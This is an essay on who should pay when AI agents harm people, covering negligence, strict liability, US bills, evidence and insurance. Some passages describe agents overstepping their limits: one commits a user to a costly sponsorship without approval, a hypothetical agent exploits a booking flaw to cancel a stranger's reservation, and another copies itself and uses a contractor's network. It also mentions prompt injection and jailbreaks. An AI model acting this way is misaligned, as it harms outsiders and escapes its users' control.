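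Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as flexible and better than strict liability at taking account of benefits to other people. The same model may write code and sales emails, and judges can apply "reasonable care" to both without a new statute. As for the benefits, suppose each payment is worth 7 cents to the business and 3 cents to other people, such as suppliers who get their money sooner. The payment is worth making, because the total benefit of 10 cents exceeds the cost of 8 cents. But under strict liability the business would not make it, because it would have to pay 8 cents for something worth 7 cents to it.

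The arithmetic is sound, but it's an odd reason to leave the loss with the 100 people whose money disappeared, because they would be paying for a benefit that mostly goes to others. A government that wanted more of these payments could subsidise them openly.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but wants to change it. He wants courts to recognise claims for economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, which would help many fraud victims. He also proposes a "malfunction doctrine", under which a victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something much like a crime or clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect. The jury could still side with the developer, but a developer that expected to lose most such cases would behave much as it would under strict liability.

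### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for an agent's crimes, wants courts to treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*, he argues that negligence is too narrow because courts usually ask whether the developer left out a known precaution, when the better question may be whether it should have released the model at all. Prompt injection supports his argument, because a company can take every known precaution and still sell agents that sometimes pay criminals.

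Strict liability also encourages precautions that outsiders don't know about. Suppose the developer's engineers could retrain the model for $50,000 and prevent $80,000 of the remaining losses. A victim suing in negligence would have to discover that the retraining was possible. A strictly liable developer would save $30,000 by retraining, whether or not anyone else found out.

Weil would add punitive damages where an ordinary harm came from a fault that could have caused a catastrophe. If a fault costs someone $100,000 each time it occurs and also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, its expected cost is about $5.1 million per occurrence. No developer could pay for the disaster, so courts would charge developers for the risk when they cause smaller harms and can still afford to pay. This would be hard to apply because nobody has the data to estimate the chance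 of a disaster.

At the September Senate hearing, Paul Ohm also encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, Roll Call reports. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A rule like this would shift the $200,000 loss from the victims to the developer, as long as it covered lost money.

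One objection to all such rules is that they raise the price of agents but not of the people they replace. With the filter, agents in the example err once in 100,000 payments. A higher price would send some businesses back to human clerks, and if clerks err once in 5,000 payments, more outsiders would lose money. This harm is real but limited when the price rises by only 2 cents a payment, and employers already have to pay for many of their clerks' careless mistakes.

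The choice of rule also affects whether developers look for dangers. Under negligence, an internal test that reveals a danger can later help a victim prove that the developer knew about it, so the developer may prefer not to run the test. A strictly liable developer pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it gains by finding faults it can fix. But it still has a reason to keep the results quiet, because they could help victims trace a harm to its model. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, so he wants government bodies or independent experts to check their work. Such checks seem necessary under either rule.

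Some supporters would limit strict liability to disasters. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) applies when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can come from one event or build up over any 12 months, which avoids the argument over what counts as a "single incident" in the holiday-home fraud. A court would still have to decide whether lost deposits were property damage. The bill would not cover the 100 victims in the payments example.

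### Charging whoever runs the model

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face attack, proposes that whoever runs a model should be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. Anthropic would be liable for Claude even when it ran on Google's hardware. Google would be liable for Moonshot's Kimi if Google ran it, and a private person for a copy of DeepSeek on their own computer. The reasoning is close to Calabresi's. The post argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm bears full responsibility for it, because that party then spends money on safety instead of on paperwork to prove it wasn't at fault.

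Holding whoever runs a model liable is an easy rule to apply, and whoever runs the model can watch its output and switch it off. But the company running the model isn't always the one that can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a travel company's sales agent uses Claude through Anthropic's servers, Anthropic would pay for the agent's false promises about holiday homes. The travel company could spend $3 a sale to confirm that each home is available, but it would have less reason to do so if Anthropic were liable.

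The post would also apply the rule to crimes, by asking whether the AI had the necessary intent. Readers objected to this more than to anything else. One wrote that if his dog bit someone, he should pay the medical bills, but nobody should treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. Another thought that individuals would set up a limited company to run the model. The first objection applies only to criminal liability, but the second also affects civil liability, because a company with no money couldn't pay damages.

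Another objection was that an AI is a machine, and the law doesn't impose strict liability for machines that malfunction. The reply was that a tractor used to plant seeds won't break into a neighbour's shed to steal some, but an AI agent might do something comparable to complete its task. That is a good reason to think an agent's errors are harder to anticipate than a tractor's, but it doesn't settle whether the person running the agent or the company that trained it should pay.

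### Dividing the loss

Several parties often influence what an agent does, so it seems fair to divide the loss among them. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that businesses hosting or deploying a model may deserve some of it when their choices contributed to the harm.

But a fixed division could make matters worse. Suppose a statute put 70% of every loss on the developer and 30% on users. In the payments example, the filter would save the developer 70% of $800,000, or $560,000, which is less than the filter costs. The users' check would save them 30% of $100,000, or $30,000, which is half what the check costs. Each side would skip a precaution worth taking, and the yearly loss would stay at $1 million. Avoiding this requires shares that depend on what each party did.

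Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, bases responsibility on how the user and the agent divided the planning. If the user directs every step, the AI is a tool, and ordinary product liability applies. Often the user sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, or the agent gives advice and the user carries it out. Yao treats these cases as collaboration and borrows from the rules for independent contractors and professional advisers. Yao calls it "autonomous drift" when an agent changes its intermediate goals or takes unapproved steps without checking with the user. The closest legal comparison is an employee acting outside the scope of his work, and by that comparison the user would usually not be liable. Yao combines this with strict product liability, which would move the loss towards the developer.

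One of Yao's cases comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao considers the agent authorised to look for a way into the forum but not to agree to the sponsorship. The main evidence would be the interaction log, which would show whether the agent ever asked Heyneman to approve the sponsorship.

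This method suits a dispute between a user and the company that supplied the agent. It is too expensive for an outsider who lost $2,000 and would need a lawyer to read the log of a fifty-step task to find out whom to sue. Such a victim would do better to claim the full amount from one company, which could then use the log to recover the other parties' shares. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) takes roughly this approach. Under it, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable to the victim, with each one's share depending on how much it contributed to the harm.

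British law already works in a similar order for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A victim who was partly to blame receives less. The person in charge of the car receives nothing if the crash happened entirely because he carelessly let it drive itself when that wasn't appropriate. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to implement fully in 2027, will also protect that person from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, though he will still have to take over when the car signals him to.

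A similar law for agents could make one company pay outsiders for any harm an agent caused while doing its advertised task. The user would become responsible if he ignored a clear request to step in. The comparison with cars is imperfect because control can pass between user and agent many times during one errand, whereas a car at any moment either is or isn't driving itself. Officials also decide in advance which cars may drive themselves, but no official approves agents before people use them. The law would also have to define a clear request, which probably shouldn't include an approval box that the user has already clicked forty times that day.

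### How the AI LEAD Act divides responsibility

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 30 September 2025. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, in which case the parents can sue the maker.

Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* would let victims sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Harm includes financial injury, so people who lost only money could sue. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had "exercised all possible care" and had no contract with the victim.

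Despite that wording, victims in the payments example might still bear the $200,000. They would normally need to show a reasonable alternative design, and this developer has already installed the filter. But a court may also infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause, and an agent taking $2,000 from a stranger could well qualify. If courts routinely drew that inference, developers would pay for most of the remaining errors. If they rarely did, the bill would work much like negligence law extended to lost money, which would still be a large improvement for victims of fraud.

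Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss the deployer on request, provided the developer was in the case and able to pay. Because ordinary carelessness isn't one of these grounds, a travel company that skipped an obvious check might escape a claim under the bill, although a victim might still be able to sue it under state negligence law.

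The bill's definitions blur this division. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and an AI system broadly enough to include most software that helps make decisions. HubSpot, which writes the software around OpenAI's models, would probably count as the developer of its own agents. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system, including a private person who asks an agent for a gym class.

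The bill would bar developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, and it would let a deployer that paid in the developer's place recover the money. States could still pass stronger protections. A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would create similar claims against developers but override the states' own AI frameworks, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

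### Open-weight models and criminal orders

The proposals differ most when the developer has lost control of its model or the user is a criminal. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model.

| Proposal | Who pays when an open-weight agent harms an outsider? | Who pays for a criminal order? |
|---|---|---|
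| Negligence | Anyone who was careless, including a developer that released the model without proper tests | The criminal, and the developer if its safeguards were unreasonable |
| Strict liability for developers | The developer, even though others now run the model | The criminal, and the developer if the rule extends to misuse |
| Liability for whoever runs the model | The business or person running that copy | The company running the model, or the criminal if he runs his own copy |
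| Shares based on the interaction | The user and the developer, in shares that depend on the log, if anyone kept one | Mostly the criminal, because he chose the goal |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, or the deployer if the court can't reach the developer | The criminal, and the developer if a defect made foreseeable misuse unreasonably dangerous |

Strict liability for developers works least well for open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can cover the $200,000 it owes by adding 2 cents to the price of each of the 10 million payments, but a company that gives its model away would owe the same amount and collect nothing. It also can't install a filter later or close a fraudster's account. Many developers would probably stop publishing their models. Supporters could reply that strict liability is meant to have this effect, because the decision to publish is the developer's last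 chance to prevent harm. But researchers and small firms that use free models would lose benefits for which the developer was never paid, so Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits to other people is particularly strong here.

The Future of Life Institute offers a compromise for catastrophic harm. A developer that released a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years, but only for catastrophes that were reasonably foreseeable. The time limit makes the risk easier to plan for, but it is somewhat arbitrary, since a downloaded model does not become safer after five years.

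Holding whoever runs the model liable works better when a business builds an agent on a free model, because the business chose the model and controls the agent's access, but it works badly against an anonymous person with a copy at home. The AI LEAD Act would have a similar effect for many foreign models. If an American company ran Kimi and a US court had no power over its developer, Moonshot, the company could be liable to the same extent as Moonshot would have been. Businesses would then have a good reason to test a free model before giving it access to customers' money.

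A criminal who orders a fraud should pay for it, but victims often can't find him, or he has spent the money. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, told the US Senate that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. A developer that runs its own model can prevent some of this misuse cheaply by closing accounts and fixing known jailbreaks. Calabresi's test would support making the developer pay if it failed to do so.

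Holding a careful developer liable for the frauds that remain is harder to justify. Honest users would pay for them through higher prices, and the developer could reduce its liability by refusing requests that merely resembled fraud, such as a shop's request for an urgent payment reminder. A developer can also measure its model's unprompted errors by running the same task many times, but the number of frauds depends partly on how many criminals use the model and how hard they try. These are good reasons to make developers liable for crimes a user ordered only if they were careless, even for people who favour strict liability when an agent takes a stranger's money unprompted. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe such as a biological attack, where the harm could be so great that a developer ought to consider whether any safeguard is good enough. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic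 harm gives help with a bioweapon as an example of the danger.

### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration would rather hold developers liable than write new safety rules. Stanciuc reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that "the best way to guarantee safety" is for creators to be liable for what they build. Bessent and David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

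A good economic argument for this preference is that lawsuits have an advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, as Shavell pointed out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A regulator might order the $600,000 filter for an agent that hardly ever handles money, or fail to hear of a better one. A developer that expects to pay for harm can choose the precautions itself. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed something similar. His draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would reinforce the common law and set a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

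But many fraud victims would lose their lawsuits under existing law, and developers have little to fear from those suits. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. Bessent's principle that creators are liable describes the CLAIM Act better than it describes the existing law he wants to keep.

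The federal government's position also leaves out a large category of harm, the harm third parties cause by misusing AI tools. An earlier federal framework, as summarised by The Fulcrum, opposed holding developers responsible for such misuse and warned Congress against open-ended liability. Without an exception, that would protect even a developer that had carelessly ignored a known jailbreak.

Besides relying on lawsuits, the administration has told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its new Super Intelligence Force issued the order on 9 October and warned that it would not tolerate delay, though Eastland reports that it did not specify the consequences. An order to disclose is useful because lawsuits can't deter harms that nobody reports or traces. Shavell argued more generally that liability works poorly when those who cause harm are likely to escape suit.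 The 100 victims in the payments example live in different places and have each lost $2,000, so many of them may never sue. A developer that expects only 20 claims expects to pay only a fifth of the cost that strict liability is supposed to put on it.

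## Can victims prove their case and collect?

Suppose a woman pays $300 for a weekend in a cottage, with no refund if she cancels. Another traveller asks his AI agent to find him a room in the same village, which is fully booked. The agent uses a flaw in the booking site to cancel her reservation, then books the cottage for him. The site's records show an ordinary cancellation, so she doesn't get her money back. A liability rule will help her only if she can find someone to sue, prove what happened and collect.

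Suppose she has to learn that an agent was involved, find out whose it was, get the records and show that someone was at fault. If each step succeeds half the time, independently of the others, she wins one time in 16, and her claim is worth about $19 before costs. Making one step certain would only raise that to about $38.

### Whose agent was it?

The woman will probably blame a glitch or a hacker. The booking site has a record of who took the cottage next, but that person may have got it just by refreshing the page, and the site is unlikely to give her a customer's name without a court order. In the United States, she can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then subpoena the site. In England, she can ask for a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires someone caught up in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. Either would cost far more than $300 if she hired a lawyer.

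The search gets harder when several agents share a task. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

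Arbel and colleagues want the law to tie every act of an agent to a human. They propose "algorithmic corporations", companies that humans own and AIs run, which could hold property and be sued. The woman could then sue the company, but she might not collect much, because its owner could leave very little money in it.

A simpler proposal is to give agents identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that a unique identifier could link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the access tokens many programs already use can't connect what one agent does at different companies, or connect a subagent to the agent that created it. But criminals could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents.

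### What a digital signature can prove

Engineers are working on a standard way for agents to sign their requests to websites. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. If the traveller's agent had signed the cancellation, the booking site could have told which provider's agent sent it, and the provider could have looked up the customer.

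A valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent or whether anyone authorised its request, according to the draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). Signing is optional, and an operator can abandon one web address and set up another. The standard is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own registry system, but the draft standard supports them on this point.

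Of the 30 agent products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, and only seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check.

Operators also have a reason to hide that their agents are AIs. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that a program that declared itself to be an AI lost access to between a fifth and a quarter of the sites that served it when it posed as an ordinary browser. Anthropic's own web-fetching program got through to most of those sites, so large companies lose little access by identifying their agents. People running agents built on open frameworks lose more, and their agents may also be the hardest to trace.

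### Who holds the evidence?

Even if the woman finds the traveller, she has to show whose choice caused her loss. He may have told the agent to get the cottage by any means, the deployer may have removed an approval step, or the developer may have ignored earlier reports of the same behaviour. The evidence is likely to be spread among several companies.

| Record | Who probably has it | What it could show |
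|---|---|---|
| The traveller's instruction | The traveller and the deployer | Whether he asked for any free room or for this cottage |
| The agent's actions and approval requests | The deployer | Whether the agent cancelled her booking, and whether he approved it |
| The model's inputs and outputs | The developer, or whoever runs the model | Whether a planted instruction or the model's own plan led to the cancellation |
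| Requests to the website | The booking site | When the cancellation arrived, from where, and whether the agent signed it |
| Earlier complaints and test results | The developer and the deployer | Whether they should have expected this |

A signed record of the traveller's consent, like the payment mandates that Google and others have developed, would show what he authorised. It could clear him and leave her with a claim against the deployer or developer.

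Companies may delete these records before anyone asks for them. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip. If a deployer erased its logs after 30 days, a victim who found out after 81 would have lost her best evidence. American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a deployer that has received no complaint may not expect one. In federal court, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

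English claimants usually have six years to sue in negligence, so even a rule requiring logs to be kept for one year would leave some of them without evidence. But keeping all of an agent's logs for years would put its user's privacy at risk, because they can contain emails, medical details and bank statements. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a short record of every action that affects someone other than the user, such as a payment or a cancellation, and delete the rest sooner.

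### Standards and bills in 2026

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up these problems in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked how organisations could keep tamper-proof logs and connect each action to a human's authorisation. The paper received more than 600 responses. The demonstration project was still only planned in November, according to the programme for a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project will start with agents inside businesses and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, such as the traveller's agent when it deals with the booking site.

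The House bill on identifying agents has a similar gap. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The bill would direct NIST to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems and verifying who built and operates it. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs, and that most organisations could ignore them. Federal contractors would be under more pressure to comply. A booking site that adopted the standards might be able to identify the traveller's agent, but neither account mentions a right for victims to see what the site found.

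Other bills would help in different ways. A draft of Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require an agent's provider to keep real-time records that the user can review, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. A stranger would need a court order to see them. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would require automated web crawlers to identify themselves and would let the FTC seek penalties, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026). It targets programs that harvest data, so it may not cover an agent that makes bookings. The AI Kill Switch Act would require top AI firms to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

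Access to incident reports could help the woman a good deal. Forty reports of agents cancelling strangers' bookings, for example, would suggest that the developer knew of the danger, while a single cancelled booking looks like bad luck.

### Inferring fault without the logs

Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the event itself. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. In an early example, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He won without showing who had been careless, because barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless.

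The strength of the inference depends on how often the harm happens even when people are careful. Suppose careless deployers' agents cancel strangers' bookings ten times as often as careful deployers' agents do. If half of all agents belong to careless deployers, there is about a 91% chance that a cancellation came from a careless deployer's agent. If only one agent in twenty does, the chance is about 34%, too low for the woman to win on the cancellation alone. Developers can't yet prevent every such error, so the inference is weaker than it was for the barrel.

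She also has to show whose carelessness it was. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's Supreme Court let him rely on the inference against all the doctors and nurses who had looked after him, and left them to explain what had happened. The companies behind an agent are in a similar position, since they have the records and the victim doesn't. But courts have been reluctant to extend *Ybarra* to defendants who weren't working together on the claimant's care.

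A legislature could instead shift the burden of proof, as the EU's directive does for some product claims. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) suggests presuming that a developer is liable if its agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could avoid liability by showing that it had complied or, where no standard existed, that it had reasonable safeguards. This would help victims most where standards are clear, and there are still few for agents. The woman might also need the logs to show that the agent had departed from a standard.

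### Many small claims together

A victim who lost $300 could sue in small-claims court without a lawyer, but such courts are badly suited to disputes about model training. In the United States, victims can sometimes join a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. If one faulty update cost 5,000 people $300 each, their combined claim would be $1.5 million. A lawyer who took a third could earn $500,000, which would justify hiring experts and demanding the developer's records.

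A federal court will usually allow a class action for damages only if the questions the victims share outweigh those particular to each of them. This is easier to show when the agents ran on identical copies of a model, because one update may explain every loss. But users may have given different instructions, such as to book any room or a particular cottage, and the agents may have used different tricks. The lawyers must also find victims who may not know that an agent harmed them.

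Group claims are harder to bring in England. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because it sought damages without proof of what had happened to each of them. In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of groups of consumers under a 2020 directive.

A state attorney general can sue without first finding every victim, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. An attorney general can also demand documents before suing, which the woman can't, but is unlikely to investigate a case involving only one cottage.

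### Terms that bind users but not strangers

Users face another obstacle, the terms of service they have usually accepted. OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The terms also sent most disputes to private arbitration, one customer at a time, unless the customer opted out within 30 days. Anthropic's consumer terms of 2024 had a similar cap but sent disputes to courts in San Francisco. Companies revise such terms often, so users have to check which version applies to their claim.

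American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses that ban group claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court made a couple arbitrate individually over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Few people would go through arbitration for $30, or even $300.

The woman accepted no terms from the traveller's deployer, so neither the cap nor the arbitration clause should bind her. But she may have her own account with that company. A man sued Disney over his wife's death after a meal at a Disney World restaurant, and in 2024 Disney argued that he had to arbitrate because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after public criticism. An AI company with hundreds of millions of customers could make a similar argument against many of the strangers its agents harm.

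Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that developers want such terms because they can't predict how customers will use an agent and don't want to accept risks they can't measure. Gabison and Xian therefore recommend that providers and users divide liability by contract, but such a contract leaves out strangers. Haykel discusses a compromise in which a developer that passed an audit would be immune from claims by its customers but not from claims by outsiders.

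Users can also recover less, or nothing, if they were careless themselves. Haykel counts five US jurisdictions, including Virginia and the District of Columbia, where a claimant who was even 1% at fault gets nothing. Twelve states reduce damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault, however large it is. Of the other 33, ten bar a claimant who was 50% at fault and 23 bar one who was 51% at fault. A user who lost $300 and was as much at fault as the developer could therefore recover $150 or nothing, depending on the state. These rules should not affect the woman, who did nothing wrong.

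### Defendants who can't pay

Winning in court is little use against a company with no money. The threat of liability also does less to make such a company careful, as Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a harm of size L happens with probability p and the company has assets A, the company expects to pay only

p × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose a small deployer has $50,000, and each year there is a 10% chance that its agent will cost 1,000 strangers $300 each. The expected harm is $30,000 a year, so a $20,000 safeguard that prevents it is worth buying. But the deployer can't lose more than $50,000, so its own expected loss is only $5,000, and it saves money by skipping the safeguard.

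The same is true of the largest developers when the harm is big enough. A developer worth $500 billion could pay at most a tenth of the damages for a $5 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it at most a tenth of the incentive it should have.

Making the developer pay when a deployer can't would help with the first problem but not the second. Another possibility is a compensation fund that pays victims regardless of who was at fault. Haykel points to the US vaccine injury programme, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, and to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which can pay first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Recovering the money matters because companies might take less care if a shared fund paid for everything. If joining were voluntary, the safest companies might stay out to avoid paying for the others.

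### What insurers will cover

Insurance can provide money that a small deployer doesn't have. Older business policies often didn't mention AI, so they may have covered it by default. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are increasingly addressing AI explicitly, sometimes by covering it but more often by excluding it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, described in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). One removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from general liability cover. Another removes only personal and advertising injury. The third removes injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work. The definition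 of generative AI, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, probably includes most agents, because it covers a trained system that can create "content or responses", including text and code.

These exclusions may make little difference to the woman with the cancelled cottage, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and damage, and her loss is purely financial. She would more likely depend on the deployer's errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in a company's services. But in 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for errors and omissions, directors' and fiduciary policies that applies to any use or development of AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that even without an exclusion, policies written with a human decision-maker in mind may not clearly cover a loss caused by a system acting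 alone.

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the new exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, and she expected rapid adoption. She also thought some insurers would rather charge extra for AI risks than lose customers.

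A few companies were selling such cover in 2025. Armilla, a Canadian firm, offered a policy through Lloyd's of London that paid for legal claims when an AI tool performed worse than expected. Such a policy might not cover the cottage, because an agent that makes one such error in 20,000 tasks may be performing as well as its insurer expected.

Gabriel Weil has proposed making liability insurance compulsory for AI systems. Britain requires drivers to have it, and motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar body for agents could pay people who can't find out whose agent harmed them, or whose defendant has no money. Claimants would still have to show that an agent was involved, and some would blame an agent for losses that had another cause.

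The main objection is that insurers lack loss data. If similar agents have been used for a combined 1,000 years without a claim, an insurer can be 95% confident only that the yearly claim rate is below about 0.3%. The expected cost of a $1 million policy could then be anything from almost nothing to $3,000 a year. Lawsuits don't yet provide the missing data. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, but McMullin says most have concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination.

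Identical copies make pricing even harder, because an insurer with 10,000 customers on one model could face most of its claims in the same week. If insurers refused to sell the cover, a law requiring it would in effect ban agents. Haykel suggests a federal incident reporting programme to collect the missing data, and pilot compensation schemes in narrow areas, such as unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount. Compulsory insurance could also start small, with a low limit on what each policy must cover, which would be enough for a $300 loss but not for a disaster.
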